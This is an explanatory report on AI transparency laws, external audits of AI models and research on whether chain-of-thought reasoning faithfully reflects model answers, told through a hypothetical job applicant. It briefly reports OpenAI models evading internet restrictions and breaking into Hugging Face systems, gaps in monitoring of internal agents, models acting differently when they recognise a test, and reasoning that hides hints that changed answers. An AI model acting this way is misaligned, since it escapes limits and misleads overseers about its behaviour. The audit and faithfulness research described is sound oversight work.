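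Security is a better reason for withholding some details. An exact description of a company's defences could help someone steal the model's weights. But eight of the 13 companies gave an adequate general description of their measures against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues argue that such general descriptions reduce security little, if at all. A security reason for concealing which languages the training data contains would be even harder to find.

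On the main topics within upstream resources, some companies scored 0% and others 90% or more. Wan and colleagues infer that company priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures. Business models also seem to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for upstream resources as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation. One company had declined to take part because it thought such transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all have business customers.

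Trade secrecy and security are much stronger objections to publishing information than to disclosing it confidentially. A regulator can read a list of data sources without giving it to a competitor, though each additional copy adds some risk of a leak.

### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers who make generative AI available to people in the state to publish a summary of their training data. The law covers free systems and releases going back to 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, when the developer collected them, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them.

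A firm that substantially modifies another company's model, for instance by fine-tuning it, can also count as a developer. If the screening firm had done this and offered the modified model to the public, it might have to provide its own summary.

AB 2013 sets no penalties. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", so it is unclear how much detail the state can demand.

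The first summaries give little detail. OpenAI's covers its systems together and lists broad categories of data, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. An illustrator might learn a dataset's name and collection period from such a summary, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

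xAI sued to block the law. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* (2026) quotes its description of a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the state is taking its property, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to publish a summary violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to reveal.

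The speech argument could affect many other transparency laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that American courts use three tests when a government compels a company to speak:

- Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must show that it has narrowly tailored the law to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
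- The *Zauderer* test allows the state to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden. Most laws survive.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market, and applied the Central Hudson test. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, once the court had more evidence.

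The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the law serves the public interest because large companies would otherwise control what people can learn about systems they use every day.

Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that a disclosure law is easier to defend when it requires facts, such as the sources of training data, than when it requires judgements, such as an assessment of possible bias. However, the bookkeeper has more use for an assessment of bias than for a list of websites. A legislature could perhaps reduce the problem by requiring measurements, such as the average scores of otherwise identical applications with and without a career gap, which are closer to fact than a statement about whether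 the model is fair.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose AI models. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Open Future, a group that had proposed a stricter version, criticizes the template in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting broad ranges for dataset sizes and requiring very little information about licensed data.

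The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four developers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rule at that time. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not cover newer models.

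Companies' other documents do not supply this missing information. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's list of data sources, which includes public datasets, crawled data, licensed data and user data. Almost any large developer could publish the same list, so it would not help the bookkeeper find out whether this model had learned from old hiring decisions.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53

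Another California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. A safety framework is a company's plan for deciding when a model is dangerous and which safeguards it then needs. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements.

A company's framework can help a regulator establish fault, for example if the company promised in it to run a certain test before release and then skipped the test. But California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, concentrates on catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Harms such as an unfair score on a job application are far below that threshold.

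SB 53 may also be more open to a constitutional challenge than AB 2013, because assessing a risk involves judgement. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. In another case, the same court suggested that a state could make social media companies disclose policies they already had. A court might therefore treat a company's existing safety framework differently from a risk assessment that the state ordered it to write.

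### Contents without reasons

Even a complete list of training data would not show how the developer chose it. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that people can challenge a decision about data only if they know how and why somebody made it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, which collect pages automatically, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. Documentation written afterwards tends to describe an orderly process, which hides the points where the developer could have decided differently.

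Even if a summary disclosed that the training data included old hiring records, the bookkeeper would not know whether anyone at the developer had noticed that past employers penalised career gaps, or had decided against removing the records. Whether the company was at fault could depend on these facts.

Orr's argument is less convincing for copyright, where a photographer first needs to know whether the dataset contains her pictures. AB 2013 also requires developers to explain why they cleaned or processed their data. Requiring longer explanations might not help much, because a company writing for the public can choose the most flattering version. Emails, meeting notes and rejected proposals from the time would be better evidence. Developers are unlikely to publish those, but an authority with the right powers could ask for them.

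### What the EU can demand

The AI Office gained such powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied to new models for a year, but the Office could not enforce them until then. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and a client note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) set out which documents a developer must have and who may receive them.

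| Document | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | The AI Office, on request |
| Summary of the training content | Everybody |

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties if those models pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

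The AI Office can request information and documents. It can also get access to a model and evaluate it, so it does not have to rely on the developer's own tests. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to fix the problem and, in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. A developer also risks a fine if it ignores a request, supplies inaccurate information or refuses access to a model.

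It is uncertain how often the AI Office will use these powers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss the rules with a developer, as its first tool of choice. Staffing is another constraint. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

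People outside the AI Office can report possible violations to it. The office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. The screening firm could use the second channel if the developer refused to supply information it was required to provide.

Any person or organisation can use a separate complaint tool, but only to complain about providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The screening service is in neither group, because the firm built it on another company's model. If the bookkeeper lived in the EU, she would have to complain about it to a national authority.

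### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler concludes that the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready.

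These requests concerned companies' general practices, although the AI Office can also ask about a particular incident. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that a request for information is not a public finding. Outsiders know that the companies received questions, but not what they answered or whether the Office was satisfied.

The answers could still matter in a later investigation because each one records what a company told the regulator about its practices, and when. If the company's internal documents contradict that account, it may be held responsible for the false statement as well as for any harm.

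### What the applicant still cannot obtain

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would help the bookkeeper more than its rules for general-purpose models, because they cover particular uses of AI, including the screening of job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to keep the logs they control.

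These duties were due to start in August 2026. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The postponement did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. For 16 months, the AI Act therefore places more requirements on how the developer documents the model than on how the screening firm uses it to score people.

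Under the rules now in force, the bookkeeper can read the training-data summary if the developer has published one. Those rules do not entitle her to see the developer's technical documentation, the information it gave the screening firm, its answers to the AI Office, the firm's system prompt, or any tests on applicants with career gaps. A fine on the developer would not compensate her.

She may have other legal routes, since a court can order disclosure in a claim for damages and some laws give individuals a right to an explanation. But these routes depend partly on what the screening firm recorded, and the AI Act does not require the firm to build logging into its service until December 2027.

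## Testing a model from outside and choosing the access an auditor needs

An investigator who cannot obtain a company's records may still be able to test its model. Any customer of the screening firm could submit applications to the service and study the scores without the developer's help. The bookkeeper can't, because the firm deals only with employers, but a tribunal might appoint an expert to test it this way.

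Such a test can form part of an audit. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an organisation's actions or properties and communicating the result. The auditor has to choose what to examine, which version of it, and what access to ask for, and each choice limits what the audit can prove.

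### What to audit, and in which version

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three types of audit. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model, model audits examine the model before release, and application audits examine a product built on it. New York City's mandatory bias audits of automated hiring tools are application audits.

An application audit would be most useful to the bookkeeper, because it would test the model together with the screening firm's system prompt. If it found a penalty for career gaps, a model audit could repeat the test with a neutral prompt to see whether the penalty came from the model. A governance audit might then establish whether the developer knew about it. Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should combine all three, so that the findings from each inform the others.

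An auditor investigating a past harm needs the model version that produced the disputed output, with the same prompt, filters and settings. If the provider has retired that version, tests on its successor provide only indirect evidence.

Audits meant to prevent harm need to cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, but many outside evaluators have tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies often use a model internally long before they release it. A test of the final version could not have caught an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI models got around restrictions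 on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what the auditor can see and do.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | A failure exists, or a feature changes the output, under the conditions tested |
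| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as token probabilities | More precise measurements of the same effects |
| White-box | Inspect weights and activations, and fine-tune the model | Stronger evidence about worst-case behaviour, hidden abilities and causes |
| Outside-the-box | Examine code, training data, documentation and the developer's own tests | What the developer did and knew, and where a problem may have started |

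An auditor with black-box access can prove that a harmful output is possible by finding one, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because nobody can try every input. The auditor also can't tell which part of the system produced a response. A refusal, for example, could come from the model or from a separate filter.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the model's input or internal values would affect its output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to train out. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to flatter users' political views. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. If a classifier applied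 to the model's internal representations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence that the model does not do this.

Neither kind of access shows why the developer made its choices. To learn that, the auditor needs documents and probably access to the developer's staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as arguing that without people to explain them, a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

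### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry that auditors could leak model weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through an interface. The interface needs careful design, since an auditor could use some internal values to reconstruct the weights. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest can add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing.

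These precautions reduce the risk of a leak without removing it. But developers already accept a similar risk from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. So security seems a good reason to control how auditors work, but a weak reason to limit every audit to black-box tests.

Deciding what an auditor can publish is harder. Information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The auditor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

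### How to run a counterfactual test

Black-box access is enough for a counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes one feature of the input and measures whether the output changes. To test the effect of the bookkeeper's career gap, an auditor could:

1. Fix the model version, system prompt and settings, and record them with every response.
2. Prepare two copies of her application that differ only in the gap.
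3. Submit each copy many times, in random order, because the score varies by chance and the service might change during the test.
4. Compare how often each copy reaches the employer's cut-off of 60.

Suppose the original reaches 60 in 24 of 200 runs, and the copy without the gap does so in 90 of 200. The pass rates are 12% and 45%, a difference of 33 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.042,

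which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 41 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a difference that large.

Changing only one thing is harder. If the auditor fills the gap with a job, the bookkeeper also gains fourteen months of experience. Moving the dates of her earlier jobs closes the gap but makes her career start later. The auditor can try several such edits and see whether they have similar effects. As a control, the auditor can also change something that should not matter, such as her house number, and see how much the scores move.

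The result applies to one application on one version of the service. To find out whether the service penalises career gaps in general, the auditor would need to test many different applications, not rerun the same one. The test also does not show how the model arrived at the lower score, though a tribunal may only need to know that the gap lowered it. Investigators of discrimination use the same procedure in paired tests, where the two cases differ only in a sign of group membership.

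### What a clean result says about rare failures

A few hundred runs can measure a large effect on scores, but they will usually miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows how many failures a day could still occur in a service with a million daily uses.

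| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A model that fails on average once in 100,000 uses has about a 97% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. In a service with a million uses a day, it would fail about ten times a day. The developer could truthfully report that the test found no failures, and someone would still be harmed on the first day.

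The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty prompts run a hundred times each do not count as 3,000 independent trials, because the model may handle those thirty well and fail on others. For the bound to hold, the auditor must also recognise every failure. If the checking method catches only 80% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 800.

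The bound offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for inputs that cause the failure instead of sending typical ones. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, which is one reason they want auditors to have white-box access.

### How good tests can mislead

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors can look for unannounced changes to a model, as Facchini did, by rerunning a fixed set of prompts at intervals and checking whether the results differ by more than chance would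 explain.

Test prompts may also differ from what people send. An auditor might submit neat one-page CVs, while real applicants upload badly scanned documents in several languages. Comparing the tests with a sample of logged requests would reveal the difference, if the deployer kept logs and let the auditor see them. A developer who knows the test in advance can also correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. The model will then do noticeably better on those cases than on new ones of similar difficulty.

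A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported a counterfactual test that kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people who appeared to work at AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes mentioned in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning therefore cannot conclude that the model was unaware of it.

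Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. That is a serious drawback for a safety audit before release, but it matters less in an inquiry into a past harm, where ordinary requests from the time may be the best evidence available.

### What auditors of leading developers have seen

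Several outside organisations obtained deeper access in 2026. In the most extensive arrangements, which Charnock and colleagues call embedded assessments, independent evaluators receive employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. The table draws on their account and on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The Transluce and Apollo Research audits had just begun or were about to begin in early December.

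| Developer and date | Auditor | Access obtained or agreed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | METR | The most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about internal AI use | Companies could redact their information or withdraw without public notice |
| Anthropic, March | One METR employee for three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents | Small team and narrow subject |
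| OpenAI, July to August | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | No queries to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |
| OpenAI, from December | Transluce for six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests and records | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI, announced in November | Six people from Apollo Research for four months | Scoped access to training, evaluations and internal use | The two sides dispute the scope |

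The deeper access produced findings that testing a public product probably would not have. At Anthropic, the METR employee tried to defeat the monitoring of internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Across the four companies, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

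Chief executives have promised outside evaluators more access than their companies have so far delivered. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

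Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had planned, and that talks were continuing. It is not yet clear who is right, but the dispute shows how much an audit depends on terms that the developer can interpret after announcing them.

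### Who chooses the auditor and controls the findings

An auditor who is paid by the developer or depends on it for future work has a reason to soften criticism. Neither METR nor Transluce takes money for this work, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies provide access and tokens, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. Both auditors also need the developer's permission to do the work.

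In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledges with unusual frankness that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Because companies could withdraw without public notice, readers also can't know whether another developer took part and left. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, a right some had under earlier arrangements.

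Transluce has editorial control over its report too, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions of non-public information. If the most serious problem concerns a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the finding will go to the board's safety committee but not to the public. Transluce plans to disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers have few other ways to judge an auditor's independence.

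Working inside the company may create a different kind of dependence. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors come to see their hosts as colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

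The developer can also influence what an audit covers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising audits around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This gives the auditor something definite to test, but a company could avoid an awkward subject by making no claim about it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

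Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable for now.

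### From voluntary access to required audits

A developer can decline outside testing when it is voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year. These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract, regardless of what the auditor could later see.

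Law can impose firmer duties. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test certain models. Charnock and colleagues propose going further, with continuous embedded assessments, public reports at least every quarter, and referral to a government body when a company does not resolve a serious problem.

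Most of this effort concerns catastrophic risks and models that escape their developers' control. None of the five audits in the table was designed to examine how a model scores job applicants, so even if all five went well, the bookkeeper would still need somebody to audit the screening service.

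## Asking the model to explain its own answer

The bookkeeper would not learn from any of those audits why she scored 41. It would be much cheaper for the screening firm to show the model her application and score and ask for the reason. The model would probably give a fluent, specific answer, perhaps that the fourteen-month gap in her employment cast doubt on her reliability.

When a model is asked to explain its answer, it generates more text, and the causes of that text are as uncertain as the causes of the answer. If it gave a low score to an application with a gap and is asked why, "because of the gap" is a plausible continuation whether or not the gap lowered the score. The explanation looks like testimony, and human witnesses can also be mistaken or lie, but a court can ask a witness how they know something and can punish perjury.

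The firm could test the model's explanation by changing 41 to 78 in the transcript and asking it to explain the score again. If the model justified the 78 just as readily, its explanations would be poor evidence of what produced a score, though they would still be evidence of which reasons fit it.

Many models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. This is potentially better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because it can affect the answer, but finding out whether it did requires an experiment.

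### Three conditions for faithful reasoning

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. If the chain of thought is faithful, everything in the prompt that matters to the answer reaches the answer through it.

*Sufficiency* means that the reasoning determines the answer, leaving little uncertainty about it, so H(A | C) is low. "Strong certificates, but an unexplained gap, so below the cut-off" is sufficient, but "The applicant has strengths and weaknesses" is not, because it could precede any score. A reader who can put the probability of rejection at 90% after reading the reasoning has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, compared with 1 bit for a reader who can only guess.

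*Completeness* means that once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Suppose two applications differ only in the surname and the model writes identical reasoning about both, yet one typically scores 41 and the other 63. The reasoning is incomplete because the surname affected the score without appearing in it.

*Necessity* means the answer depends causally on the reasoning. An investigator could change "unexplained gap" to "no gap" in the chain of thought and have the model finish from there. If the score stays at 41 over many runs, the model was probably not using that sentence.

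Reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary. It may make a convincing case for rejecting an applicant whom the model would have rejected without it. An explanation that the firm requests afterwards can never be necessary, because the model has already produced the score. It may still correctly describe how the model reached that score.

### Planting a hint

Most experiments test completeness by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

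1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate measures how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. If a hint changes 200 out of 1,000 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those 200, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 answers because the hint did not change them, so reasoning that doesn't mention it omits nothing important.

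Some of the switches may be accidental. With four options, a model that changes its first answer for an unrelated reason could choose the hinted one about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions and including only those that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment in 2023. By Young's account, they found that suggested answers shifted models' outputs, but the models left the suggestions out of their stated reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answers depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time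 on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could more often answer without it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the hint experiment to models trained to reason at length. Young gives the models' disclosure rates as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the same study's rates as "well under 20%", probably because the two summaries average over different hints and models. It also reports the study's conclusion that reading a chain of thought can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

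### Results from newer models

Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a written hint changed the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference (R² = 0.07).

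Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime. All 12 models are older than today's leading ones, but OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra suggest that disclosure has not necessarily improved since.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 open and closed models in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta concludes that the models noticed the hints and chose not to report them.

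That conclusion is too strong. The follow-up question suggested its own answer, and another part of the study shows that such prompting can mislead. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, they reported one in every trial that contained a hint, but also in 68.2% of the 220 trials that contained none. If half the questions had a hint, a report of one would be right only about 59% of the time. The program that detected reports searched for words such as "hint" and "tag", so it may have counted replies that denied seeing a hint. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

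The screening firm would face the same problem if it asked the model, "Did the career gap affect your score?" The question itself might prompt a yes, whether or not the gap affected the score.

### Why the judge matters

A person or program must decide whether a piece of reasoning discloses a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 text patterns found disclosure in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that matched no pattern raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found disclosure in 69.7%.

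| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data in the question gives C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer C without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint. In 883 of those cases, the search and panel found disclosure and Sonnet did not; the reverse happened twice. The main reason is that a response can mention a hint without giving it as a reason. For example, "The professor says C, and my own calculation also gives C" mentions the professor but presents the calculation as decisive. The pattern search counts this as disclosure, whereas Sonnet was instructed to look for dependence on the hint.

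The choice of judge also changes which models rank highest. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet. A developer could therefore mislead a tribunal by quoting a high disclosure rate, even an accurate one, without saying how it had judged the text.

Researchers also cannot check the judges' verdicts against the truth. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no gold standard for faithfulness exists, since nobody has an independent record of the model's underlying reasoning. Measurements inside the model can mislead too. When four language models judged hinted answers, they found that Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Jia and colleagues then compared the same two models using several internal measures, and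 one measure of necessity ranked them in the opposite order.

### Reasoning, summaries and visible answers

A model's reasoning often contains information that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the answer for words about the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the answer in 0.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but none of the 819 answers did.

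Keyword searches are crude, but the difference is large enough to matter. A firm that stored only the answers would have kept a mention of the hint in about a third of cases, rather than nearly nine in ten.

Some providers release a summary instead of the original reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They treat the original text, the provider's summary and the explanation shown to users as different kinds of evidence. If the screening firm has only a summary, a tribunal should find out whether the developer still has the original.

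### When the reasoning affects the answer

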